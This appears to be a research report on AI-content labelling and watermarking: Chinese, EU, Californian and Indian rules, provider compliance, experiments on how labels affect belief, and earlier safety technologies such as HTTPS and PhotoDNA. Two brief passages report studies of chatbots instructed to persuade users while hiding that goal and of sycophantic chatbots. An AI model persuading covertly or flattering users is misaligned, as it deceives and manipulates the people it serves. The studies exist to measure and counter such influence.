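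The totals probably overlap, and some of them have little to do with labels. Even the February campaign covered fabricated stories and the impersonation of public figures. Removals could also rise because more people broke the rules or because officials looked harder. The totals don't measure the share of AI posts on Douyin or Weibo that carry a label. An outsider could estimate that share by posting marked files there, as Indicator did on Western platforms.

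China's cyberspace regulator found that ByteDance's video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), its app Maoxiang and its generator site Jimeng AI had not effectively put the required marking in place, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). This was almost eight months after the rules took effect, and ByteDance is one of China's richest technology companies. Regulators had also told 12 large platforms in March to test and improve their labelling tools, Yicai Global reports. So the mandate got companies to act, but not all of them labelled content effectively.

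A fine of 100,000 yuan would be negligible for ByteDance. The regulator has more leverage through its other powers, such as summoning managers and ordering changes to a product. In this case, it also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

### The gap in the European rules

Suppose someone in Paris makes the picture of the flooded high street with ChatGPT and posts it on Instagram. OpenAI, as the provider, must put a machine-readable mark in the file. The person who posts it may have no duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the act exempts personal use, even when someone spreads a deepfake on social media. If the person regularly earns money from such posts, the use becomes professional and they must disclose the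 deepfake visibly. OpenAI's hidden mark doesn't meet that requirement.

Instagram has no duty under Article 50 of the EU AI Act to label AI-generated pictures that its users post. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 stated that platforms that only spread other people's AI content are not "deployers", the act's term for professional users of AI systems, because they have no authority over the system that made the content. According to the law firm Covington, the draft encouraged platforms to preserve the marks that identify content as AI-generated, but did not require them to.

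Meta also makes an image generator, so the act applies to it as a provider and requires it to mark the pictures people make with Meta AI. But the act doesn't require Instagram to read that mark and tell anyone about it.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) fills part of this gap. Very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, public security and fundamental rights. One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to make realistic fakes "distinguishable through prominent markings" and give users an easy way to flag them. Rijsbosch and colleagues stress that the measure is not a direct obligation. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines do recommend clear labels that remain when users reshare a post. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also signed a disinformation code that commits them to policies on manipulative AI content.

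Enforcing this would be difficult. Measures under the DSA have to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, but neither the law nor its public guidance specifies what a label should look like, which detection methods to use or how to handle wrong labels. To penalise a platform for missing labels, a Chinese official only has to find a marked file without one, but the Commission would have to argue that Instagram's efforts as a whole were inadequate, and Meta could point to the posts it removes or demotes.

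### California, India and South Korea

California comes closest to closing the gap. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Transparency Act has required image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to mark their output and offer a free detector. The law was originally due to start in January 2026, but in 2025 the legislature delayed it to the same day as the EU's rules and added duties for platforms.

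Those platform duties take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. A platform must check whether a file carries provenance data in a widely adopted format, such as Content Credentials. If the data reliably show that AI made or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it, the platform must tell users and let them inspect the details. It also must not knowingly strip the data, where technically feasible.

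These duties would address most of what went wrong in the September upload test, but only for files that carry a provenance signal. California doesn't require platforms to run classifiers, so a fake from an open model that doesn't mark its output could still appear without a label. The penalty is also small if each day of a breach counts once, at about $1.8 million for a full year, but it could be far larger if courts count every file separately.

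A platform might try to block the duties by arguing that Section 230 overrides them, the argument that defeated California's election deepfake law. The new law is easier to defend because it requires platforms to pass on information that a file already contains, while the election law required them to decide which posts were deceptive. A platform could still object that the state is forcing it to speak.

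India puts more pressure on platforms. The largest ones must ask users whether a post is AI-made, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the post if it is. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled AI content can lose its immunity for what users post. Missing labels are therefore a legal risk in India, whereas in the United States the risk comes mainly from incorrect labels. South Korea's law is closer to the EU's and applies to companies that offer AI services. Indicator reported in March 2026 that the British government was also considering requiring labels.

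### What changed at the generators

A fine can stop companies from waiting for one another to adopt. In the earlier twelve-company adoption game, a provider that stayed unmarked while the other eleven marked their output made 33 a year from their customers, compared with 12 if it joined them. An expected penalty above 21 would make joining the better choice. If regulators catch only half the holdouts, the fine must exceed 42.

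Since 2 December, the EU's penalty for failing to mark AI content has also applied to systems already on the market before August (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). But providers may doubt that anyone will catch them soon. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and Poland's AI office, the first to be ready, opened only on 28 October, according to a Chinese news report on the deadline (凤凰网科技, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

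Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts finished in June 2026. By 18 November, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 companies and other organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the section on marking and detection. Another section, on labelling deepfakes and some texts, had 219 signatories, including Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania, but no large social media platform had signed it.

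The number of signatures is a poor measure of adoption. Many signatories are small consultancies whose pictures few people will see, while Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok, xAI and the voice company ElevenLabs are not listed in the marking section. Companies outside the code must still obey the law and show in another way that their methods are adequate. Adobe may find that easy because it has attached Content Credentials for years.

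In August, Indicator and WITNESS tested whether providers had built the detectors that the new rules call for. The test covered 13 companies that, according to Indicator, have enough traffic to fall under California's law, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney, the music generator Suno and the avatar maker Synthesia. The testers could not find a dedicated public detector for seven of them. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image from its own generator.

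These results date from the first weeks of the new rules, and providers of older systems still had until December under EU law. California gave them no such extension, so Indicator concluded that the seven seemed to be breaking the law. The detectors' mistakes are more worrying than the missing tools, because a provider's own images should be the easiest for it to identify. It has the watermark key and knows the metadata format. Even a perfect public detector only helps someone who already suspects a picture and goes to the right website, whereas a label reaches everyone who sees the post.

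### Anthropic's text watermark

The law's effect is clearest for text. OpenAI had not released its own text watermark, perhaps partly because it feared losing customers. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from new Claude models, citing the EU AI Act. By early December, its list of watermarked models went back to Claude Opus 3, from 2024. A company has little commercial reason to watermark a model that old. OpenAI's provenance work on text covers only the EU, which also points to the law as the cause.

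The watermark annoyed many people who write with Claude. *Anthropic Posts 'How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content'* (2026), a response on the technology blog Daring Fireball, argued that a writing tool should offer the best words it can find and not "corrupt its output" for a watermark. It also asked whether people who quote someone else's watermarked sentence would look as if they had used AI themselves.

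The first complaint is mostly wrong. The method changes how the model picks among words it was already likely to use, and Google found no significant difference in users' ratings when it tried this on about 20 million Gemini responses. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, accepts that quality can suffer in very short texts. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, she explained that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussing it with the major providers. The complaint about quotations has more merit, although a sentence or two would rarely contain enough signal to be detected.

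A better criticism is that the watermark affects the wrong people. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that an email proofread by AI can carry a watermark while an AI-written article runs without a visible label. The act requires a visible label on AI text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The article might still contain the hidden watermark, but readers couldn't see it.

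In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick worries that people who dislike all AI use will use the watermark against those who use AI reasonably, such as non-native speakers and some disabled people. He also thinks Anthropic's marking looks broader than the law requires. The Commission exempts source code and help with standard editing, but Anthropic builds the watermark into the model, so it can appear in code comments or a heavily edited letter.

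Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* quotes a Reddit user who says the only reason to object to watermarks is "to lie to people", but acknowledges that a watermark can't reveal how someone used AI or whether they did anything wrong. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, argues that the watermark solves "the wrong provenance problem".

The EU code reduces the risk of false accusations by restricting access to less reliable detection methods. According to the law firm PLMJ, detectors should generally be free for users, but only specialists get access to methods such as detecting watermarks in free-form text. Anthropic accordingly offers its text detector to eligible groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output.

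Social media platforms aren't among the groups that Anthropic names. LinkedIn could host thousands of posts written with Claude, all watermarked as the law requires, and be unable to use the watermark to label any of them. That may be sensible, since most such posts are short and many people only want help with their English. But it means a provider can comply fully with the law without readers learning that AI was used. Anthropic also warns that six of its older models may not reliably watermark text when a developer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is.

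### Are the mandates premature, burdensome or harmful to speech?

The European Commission published its guidelines less than a fortnight before the duties began, according to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry. According to their cover note, the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) would formally apply only after adoption in all the EU's languages. In December, officials were still working on common technical standards for marks and on rules to make detectors work together, according to 凤凰网科技.

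Companies had two years' notice of the basic duty, though, and four extra months for older systems. C2PA had existed since 2021, and OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2023. The lack of a common standard for detectors is a stronger objection, because the rules could leave platforms with dozens of separate tools. But it seems a better reason to finish the standards than to postpone marking, since unmarked files shared now will be hard to identify later.

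The burden on small companies seems manageable so far. About half of the code's first 190 signatories were small and new companies. The law firm Slaughter and May says that small providers may charge for detection if it costs them a lot, and that the code doesn't require anyone to detect AI content whose marks have been removed. A start-up that builds on Claude gets text that is already watermarked, even if it uses Claude through another company's cloud service, but it must check for itself what else the law requires.

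The objection about speech depends more on the country. Masnick argues that the EU is fighting a threat that never really materialised, since people have called out most fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample counts against this. Of the 400 posts they examined from searches on risky topics, 43 (11%) were deepfakes, and most of those had no platform label. Viewers can't have relied on labels to spot the unlabelled ones, though this doesn't prove that the fakes fooled anyone.

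A government can also use a labelling system for censorship. In January 2026, a Chinese campaign against AI-altered videos led seven platforms to remove about 4,871 of them in a week, according to Xiong. These included altered versions of classic television dramas and portrayals of revolutionary figures, and labelling them would not have prevented their removal. Mandates also pose a privacy risk, and Masnick thinks governments will almost inevitably add identity requirements once marking is compulsory. A narrow duty like California's avoids much of both risks because it leaves posts up and doesn't require platforms or the state to judge whether they are true.

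### Do users see more labels?

There is strong evidence that mandates change what generators do, but much weaker evidence that they change what platforms do outside China. Four of the five platforms in Indicator's audits labelled more AI content in March 2026 than in October 2025, but Article 50 didn't apply until months later. Instagram's big improvement came between March and September, which fits the EU's deadline, but it also followed criticism from the Oversight Board and poor results in Indicator's audits. Meta announced its limits on undisclosed AI posts on 2 December, the day the EU's grace period ended, although the AI Act didn't require them.

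Rijsbosch and colleagues found that newer posts were more likely to have an AI label. They suggest several possible causes, including more AI content, better detection and more disclosure by creators, and think wider marking under the AI Act may have helped. They did not set out to assess legal compliance. Posting the same marked files from accounts in the EU, the United States and India and comparing the labels would better isolate the law's effect.

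The upload test allows one comparison across borders. The files from CapCut and Kling, which both belong to Chinese companies, carried metadata and a visible watermark, much as Chinese law requires within China. The law may not explain all of these marks, since Google's Gemini also adds a visible watermark. The four platforms, which have no firm duty to read the marks, labelled five of the seven CapCut uploads but only one of the seven from Kling, leaving more than half of the 14 unlabelled.

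Better marking has a limited effect by itself, as the earlier four-step example showed. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge told Politico that providers will need to work with platforms to display the marks, according to Uuk. The AI Act doesn't require platforms to cooperate. If California's duties take effect in January as planned, a platform that misses a signed file from OpenAI, as TikTok and YouTube did in September, could be breaking state law.

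## Would fuller adoption help users?

A law that requires platforms to label AI content doesn't ensure that the labels help the people who see them. If the labels do little good, partial adoption may be a reasonable choice, whatever the platforms' motives.

There are reasons to doubt that fuller adoption would help users. Fakes often influence people even when they are labelled as fake. Labels also make people doubt true posts with AI pictures and trust unlabelled posts a little more, possibly including unlabelled fakes. The people who most want to deceive can strip the provenance signals or use a generator that never adds them. A platform could therefore spend money and annoy honest creators by labelling harmless content, while making dangerous content look more trustworthy. Experiments support much of this argument, though some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

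### Process labels and harm labels

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) distinguish process-based labels such as "AI-generated", which describe how an image was made, from harm-based labels such as "misleading", which warn that it may deceive. In late 2023 they tested both kinds on 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

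Every label reduced belief. "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In a second experiment, a label identifying the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. If beliefs follow a bell curve, "AI-Generated" would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th, and the combined label would move them to about the 37th.

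Harm labels give a more useful warning, but somebody has to decide whether a post is misleading. Software can apply a process label as soon as it reads a manifest, whereas Meta needs its policy staff for the "High Risk" labels. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should signal whether a change matters to the audience, not just describe the technical change. That would spare the photographer who removed a speck of dust, but the platform would still have to judge which changes matter.

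### What happens to true posts

Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading images, so their results can't show how a process label affects true posts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* describes an experiment that included true posts. Its 1,354 participants, from the United States and the EU, each judged 24 posts. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each group were true. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and for the rest a third of the images were wrongly labelled or wrongly left unlabelled.

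Labels slightly raised the chance that participants would correctly reject a false claim with an AI image, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But participants who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made photos. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, even when a third of the labels were wrong.

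Suppose a town council illustrates a genuine flood warning with an AI-generated picture. A process label identifying the picture as AI-generated would be accurate but would still lead some residents to doubt the warning. Someone who passes off a real photo of an old flood as today's would get no label, and might seem more credible without one.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* gives the best estimate of how much readers discount labelled text. Its 3,861 British participants came from a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, so they represent the country better than the volunteers in most online experiments. In mid-2024 they read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, a note at the end named ChatGPT as the author. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163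 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It didn't change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may shrink as people become more familiar with AI.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels also reduced belief in true political posts. The Debrief describes an experiment with just over 400 people in which AI labels made science misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. In the larger experiments, labels made fake images less credible, so labels may work differently on scientific text.

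### What a missing label suggests

If a platform labels some AI images, people may assume that the rest are real. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this on 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with AI images and six with genuine news photographs, and rated whether the events had happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

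The two labels lowered perceived authenticity by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. Their effects may have been similar because the text below "Misleading" also stated that the post contained AI media. Perceived authenticity rose by 0.057 standard deviations for unlabelled images, about a fifth of the size of the labels' effects. This increase was statistically significant for genuine photographs, where it is welcome, but not for unlabelled AI images. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn, however, that their sample was too small to distinguish reliably between the two image types.

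Their estimates allow a rough calculation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI image by 0.091, and an unlabelled AI image gained about 0.011. If a platform labels a share *q* of its AI images, average belief in them changes by

$$-0.091q+0.011(1-q).$$

The labels reduce average belief in a platform's AI images once it labels more than about 11% of them. If it labels one third, roughly the rate for risky deepfakes in the September audit, average belief falls by 0.023. Labelling two thirds more than doubles the fall, to 0.057. People might trust unlabelled images more as they come to expect labels, but even if this tripled the increase in belief in unlabelled fakes, labelling a third of AI images would still reduce average belief slightly.

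An average gives every fake equal weight, but one believable video of an attack could matter more than a thousand labelled, harmless images. Even so, the extra trust people place in unlabelled fakes is a better reason to label more fakes than to label fewer.

### Influence that survives the label

A label can tell people that AI made something without changing how it affects them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by an OpenAI model in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing about its source. The messages moved participants' views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw a label,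 92% believed it, but the average shift differed by only 0.11 points between the AI-label and no-label groups, well within the margin of error.

But these messages were reasoned arguments, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in them. A sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, so a reader who finds it persuasive despite the label hasn't necessarily been fooled. A fake photograph persuades people by seeming to prove that something happened, and a label removes that apparent proof. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that labels can stop AI propaganda, but weaker reason to leave fabricated images unlabelled.

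A label also has to give people information they don't already have. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It shifted their views by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one, but almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When a notice also disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and hide that goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the study doesn't show whether labels are useful in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what made a post.

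Knowing more about a chatbot doesn't always help either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that was too eager to agree with people. Among 2,610 participants, explicit warnings made people trust it slightly less but had little effect on how much it influenced them.

The most worrying results concern deepfakes. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made videos in which a local official admits taking a bribe and a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. For each video, the table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

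| Video | No warning | Warning that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 87% | 47% |
| Bribe, real recording | 90% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | 56% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83% | 79% |

About half the participants relied on a deepfake after the warning, and the share was similar among those who accepted that it was fake. But the warning also removed about half of the deepfake's effect. When background noise hid the official's confession, 10% of viewers judged him guilty based on the video. The deepfake raised that to 87% without a warning and 47% with one.

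These groups had only 34 to 60 people each, and both stories were fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have judged the characters as they would in a film, where a confession counts even though everyone knows an actor is speaking. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which about 1,000 of the 1,250 UK participants watched a video of a fake witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning again reduced the video's effect without eliminating it, although this case was fictional too.

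Labelling a deepfake therefore can't undo all of its harm, and a platform may also need to limit its spread. The typical "AI info" label would probably be less effective than these warnings, which participants read before the video began. Still, removing even a quarter of a deepfake's effect would be worthwhile, since the median deepfake in the September audit had 160,000 views.

### People who hide their use of AI

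Better labelling would do least to stop the people who try hardest to deceive, since they can avoid or remove the signals that labels rely on. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* adds that they might evade labelling because unlabelled posts look more credible.

This is a good reason not to rely on labels against a well-organised influence campaign. But many people who post fakes won't go to that trouble, and in the September test platforms missed files that nobody had tampered with, so better detection would still catch some fakes.

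Most AI content also isn't meant to mislead people, but some may still prefer to avoid it, such as viewers who don't want to watch AI-generated recipe videos. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels could help people choose what to look at, though their experiment didn't measure this. Many of the streaming users Deezer surveyed wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music.

A filter can remove only the AI-made posts that the platform recognises. Suppose 30 of the next 100 posts in a feed are AI-made. If the platform recognises 27% of them, the filter removes about 8, and AI still accounts for 24% of what remains. If it recognises 80%, the filter removes 24, and AI's share drops to 8%. Wrongly filtering an honest creator's post would do more harm than wrongly labelling it, because people who used the filter would never see it. A platform could reduce that risk by filtering only posts with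 strong evidence, such as a valid manifest.

In the experiment where labels made people slightly worse at judging what was true, 75.7% of the participants who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms. Some probably overestimated how well the labels protected them. Others may have wanted to know how a picture was made, whether or not its caption was true.

### Proving that real footage is real

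As fakes improve, people also start to doubt genuine pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency photo or a similar AI image. Many of those who saw the real photo thought it was synthetic. People who believed an image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photo was authentic. This may be partly because people who already distrust an outlet are quicker to suspect its pictures.

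A false deepfake warning can also discredit a real recording. In the bribery experiment, such a warning reduced the share of participants who relied on the real confession from 90% to 66%. A politician caught on camera could benefit from the same doubt by calling the video a deepfake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

An AI label can't solve this problem, because a post without one might still be fake. Content Credentials from a camera could help, because a journalist who removes them only loses evidence, whereas a deceiver gains by removing the mark from an AI picture. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label because, in an earlier fact-checking experiment, a "Verified" label stopped people from giving unmarked headlines extra trust.

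People would have to notice and understand such a label, though. Adena and colleagues found that labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where a picture came from. A camera's signature also can't show that the caption is true, so a platform should display the date the photo was taken when it has one, which would help expose an old flood photo posted as news.

### Counting AI content instead of labelling it

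Susser and colleagues would avoid many of these problems by using watermarks to measure how much AI content a platform carries. A detector can be too unreliable to judge one post and still give a good estimate for a million. As in the earlier calculation of precision, let *r* be the share of AI posts that a detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate. If it flags a share *F* of a random sample, the share of posts that are AI-made is

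$$p=\frac{F-f}{r-f}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 60% of AI posts, wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and flags 6,900 posts in a sample of 100,000. The formula gives an AI share of 10%, with a sampling error of plus or minus about 0.3 percentage points. If the platform labeled every flagged post, about 900 human-made posts would be labeled wrongly, but these errors don't distort the estimated AI share because the formula subtracts them.

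The platform does need to know *r*. If compression had cut the catch rate to 40% without anyone noticing, the same method would report 6.6% instead of 10%. Engineers could check the rate by sending watermarked test files through the platform's upload system. The platform would still miss AI posts that never had a watermark, which Susser and colleagues call a blind spot.

Counting AI content without labelling individual items gives people less reason to resist. Creators whose posts aren't labelled don't lose likes, so they have little reason to strip the watermark. The platform avoids complaints from photographers and defamation claims, and it learns which kinds of content are increasingly made with AI, which could help it adjust its recommendations or, on a music service, its payments. Susser and colleagues expect AI companies to object less to publishing totals than to labelling individual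 items. They also suggest that a university could use such a count to redesign its assignments instead of accusing particular students.

The main obstacle is access, because outsiders can't draw a representative sample of Instagram without Meta's help, and Meta might prefer to keep an embarrassing figure private. Deezer, which has less to lose, regularly publishes its count of AI uploads.

A published count of AI-made posts wouldn't help someone decide whether a particular flood photo was real, though it might make them more cautious. It would help auditors more, because they could use it to work out what share of AI-made posts a platform labels. If X reported that 10% of its posts were AI-made and 4% had correct AI labels, its labelling rate would be 40%. Susser and colleagues warn that watermarks could become a quick fix that lets policymakers appear to be acting while they avoid harder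 decisions. A platform could misuse a count in the same way, so it should have to publish the number of labels too.

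## How did earlier safety technologies win adoption?

Better AI labels would mostly benefit a platform's users, while the platform would do the work. Other safety technologies have had the same problem. A website that encrypts its traffic mainly protects its visitors, and a phone company that vouches for a caller's number helps the person who answers, who may be another company's customer.

Companies have widely, if not completely, adopted several earlier safety technologies, including HTTPS encryption, tools that match uploads against known child abuse images, YouTube's Content ID, and phone call authentication in the United States. Researchers have measured HTTPS in enough detail to separate some of the causes of its growth. For the other three, the evidence is mostly the order of events, which can make an explanation plausible but can't prove it.

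### HTTPS

HTTPS stops anyone on the network between a browser and a website from reading or altering the pages, and uses a certificate to confirm that the browser has reached the right site. Browsers have supported it since the 1990s, but in 2015 only 30% to 45% of the pages people opened in Chrome used it, as Thompson, Acer and colleagues report in *HTTPS by default* (2025). By about 2020 the share was 95% to 99%.

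In 2015 the five largest sellers of HTTPS certificates charged an average of $178 a year for a basic one, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) in *Let's Encrypt*, and administrators often needed more than an hour to set it up. That December the non-profit Let's Encrypt, which several of these researchers founded, began giving certificates away. Its software also obtained and renewed them automatically.

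Browser makers and search engines also pressured sites to encrypt their pages. Google's search engine ranked encrypted sites slightly higher, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. In 2018, Chrome began marking all unencrypted pages as "not secure". Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS* explains that the company wanted the label to motivate site owners as well as inform visitors.

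For *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), Mirian, Thompson and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites for HTTPS support in August 2017. HTTPS worked on 60% of the top 10,000 but only 45% of the rest. A site's hosting company predicted support much better than its age or server software did. Among the less popular sites, 81% of those on Cloudflare supported HTTPS, which Cloudflare turned on automatically and free of charge. The figure was 24% at GoDaddy, which mostly charged extra, and 25% for sites that ran their own servers. These are correlations, and some owners may have chosen Cloudflare because they cared about security. But a gap this large suggests that many small sites adopted HTTPS because their owners didn't have to do anything.

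Free certificates can't explain most of the rise in encrypted page views, though. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt supplied certificates to about 35% of the HTTPS sites among the top million, but Aas and colleagues found that its certificates protected under 4% of the secure connections made by people testing new versions of Firefox. People spend most of their time on big sites, which could easily afford a certificate and usually bought one elsewhere.

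The big sites must have had other reasons for adopting HTTPS. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that the share of 100 top non-Google sites using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. The paper credits public demand and new browser features that worked only on encrypted pages. Most of the researchers worked for Google or Mozilla, which had promoted HTTPS. The password warnings came too late to have directly caused much of the rise, although Google had announced them in September 2016.

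The nearest thing to a test of a mandate is the White House's 2015 order that federal agencies move their websites to HTTPS. 18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) found that the share of agency sites using HTTPS had grown from a clear minority to a clear majority and had overtaken the private sector's. Private companies could get the same free certificates, and their visitors used the same browsers, but they were under no such order. 18F was a federal technology office reporting on the government's own success, and government sites differ from commercial ones in many ways, but the order probably made a difference.

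Switching to encryption caused website owners fewer problems than some had feared. The technology news site CNET had worried about slower pages, lower search rankings and lower ad prices. All three improved after the switch, according to conference notes published by Justia (2017), a legal information company. Helme reports in *The encrypted web is coming* that YouTube found encryption nearly eliminated many kinds of streaming error.

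Websites adopted HTTPS even though it shut some people out. In *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability*, Michaelson, Roughan and colleagues (2017) ran 3.3 million tests in late 2016 that tried an ordinary and an encrypted connection from the same device. A small share of devices had more trouble with the encrypted connection, for reasons such as old software or badly configured firewalls. A failed connection is a nuisance, but a wrong AI label can damage a photographer's reputation.

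Growth then stalled a few percentage points short of full adoption. Some of the remaining pages are hard to encrypt, such as a home router's settings page, because they can't easily get a certificate. But Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page views and found that for many, switching to encryption "simply has not received attention". Inattention may also explain why some platforms failed to read a simple metadata field.

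Google eventually changed Chrome's default. Since October 2026, the browser has asked all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). An optional setting would have reached far fewer people. Mozilla's engineers report that only about two million Firefox users ever turned on a similar mode, and about a third of them turned it off again (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, 2025).

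Chrome can put a warning on a website without the owner's consent, but content provenance has no equivalent of the browser, because only Meta can put a warning on a post inside the Instagram app. A website also gets the full benefit of encryption even if no other site uses it, whereas each company's benefit in the adoption game depends on whether other companies adopt too.

Timing matters too. Browsers used to show a padlock on encrypted sites. Some visitors could mistake it for a sign that a site was honest, but by some measures more than half of phishing sites had one. Aas and colleagues note that once encryption was widespread, browsers could instead warn about sites without it. A platform can't yet do the same with Content Credentials, because almost all genuine photos lack them and would get the warning.

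### Known child abuse images

A platform can look for known child abuse images by computing a fingerprint of each upload and comparing it with fingerprints of images that people have already reviewed. The fingerprint barely changes when someone resizes or compresses the picture, unlike the cryptographic hash in a C2PA manifest. Microsoft developed the best-known version, PhotoDNA, in 2009 with Hany Farid, now a professor at Berkeley. Facebook adopted it in 2011.

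The best recent adoption figures come from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation. Of the 57 members that answered the survey in its *Annual transparency report 2025*, 37 used PhotoDNA, and many used other image-matching tools as well or instead. Video matching was less common. Thirteen members had no way to match video, down from 17 a year earlier, even though membership had grown from the 47 companies listed in the group's *2024 Annual Report* to 60. These companies joined a group devoted to the problem and answered a voluntary survey, so adoption elsewhere is probably lower.

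Mistakes are rare because the software only has to recognise a particular picture. Farid says the rate of false matches is less than one in a billion, although outsiders have had few chances to test this. At one in a billion, a platform with 100 million uploads a day would get a false match about every ten days. With the same number of uploads, the classifier in the earlier example, which had 99% precision, produced about 9,000 wrong labels a day.

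US law requires a platform to report apparent child abuse material that it finds, but doesn't require it to look. Many large companies scan for it anyway, though a cautious lawyer might see the law as a reason not to. They probably scan because the tools are cheap and make few errors, and because hardly anyone defends the content. The risk of a scandal presumably also contributed. No study seems to have separated the effects of these causes.

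The companies also had to share lists, but their video systems were incompatible. A company that used one type of fingerprint couldn't search a list made with another, much as one provider's watermark detector can't read another's watermark. Google, Meta, the child safety group Thorn and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives the reports in the United States, worked with the Tech Coalition to make the formats compatible with NCMEC's database. By the end of 2025 the project had processed more than 784,000 videos. No company had to abandon its own system, which must have made agreement easier.

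Matching can't find abuse that nobody has seen before, so companies increasingly use classifiers as well. The number of Tech Coalition members with an image classifier rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025. Abuse in live video is harder still to detect. In *Live Online Child Abuse Still Accessible on Popular Video Calling Platforms*, a response to an Australian regulator's report, the campaign group IJM Australia welcomes better detection of images and videos but describes large gaps in live calls.

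Most AI content is new and legal, so there is no list to match it against and no agreement that a platform should act. Fingerprint matching could still help with fakes that spread widely. Once someone has confirmed that a war video is fake, a platform can use its fingerprint to find copies, even if they carry no provenance signal.

### Content ID

Content ID compares each video uploaded to YouTube with recordings that film studios, record companies and other rights holders have supplied. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track its views or collect its advertising revenue.

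YouTube introduced Content ID in 2007, the same year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over clips its users posted. American copyright law already protected platforms that removed such clips on request, and a trial court twice ruled for YouTube before the companies settled in 2014. So the law didn't clearly require Content ID. The lawsuit and YouTube's need for licences from media companies probably encouraged it to build the system, but the timing doesn't show how much each mattered.

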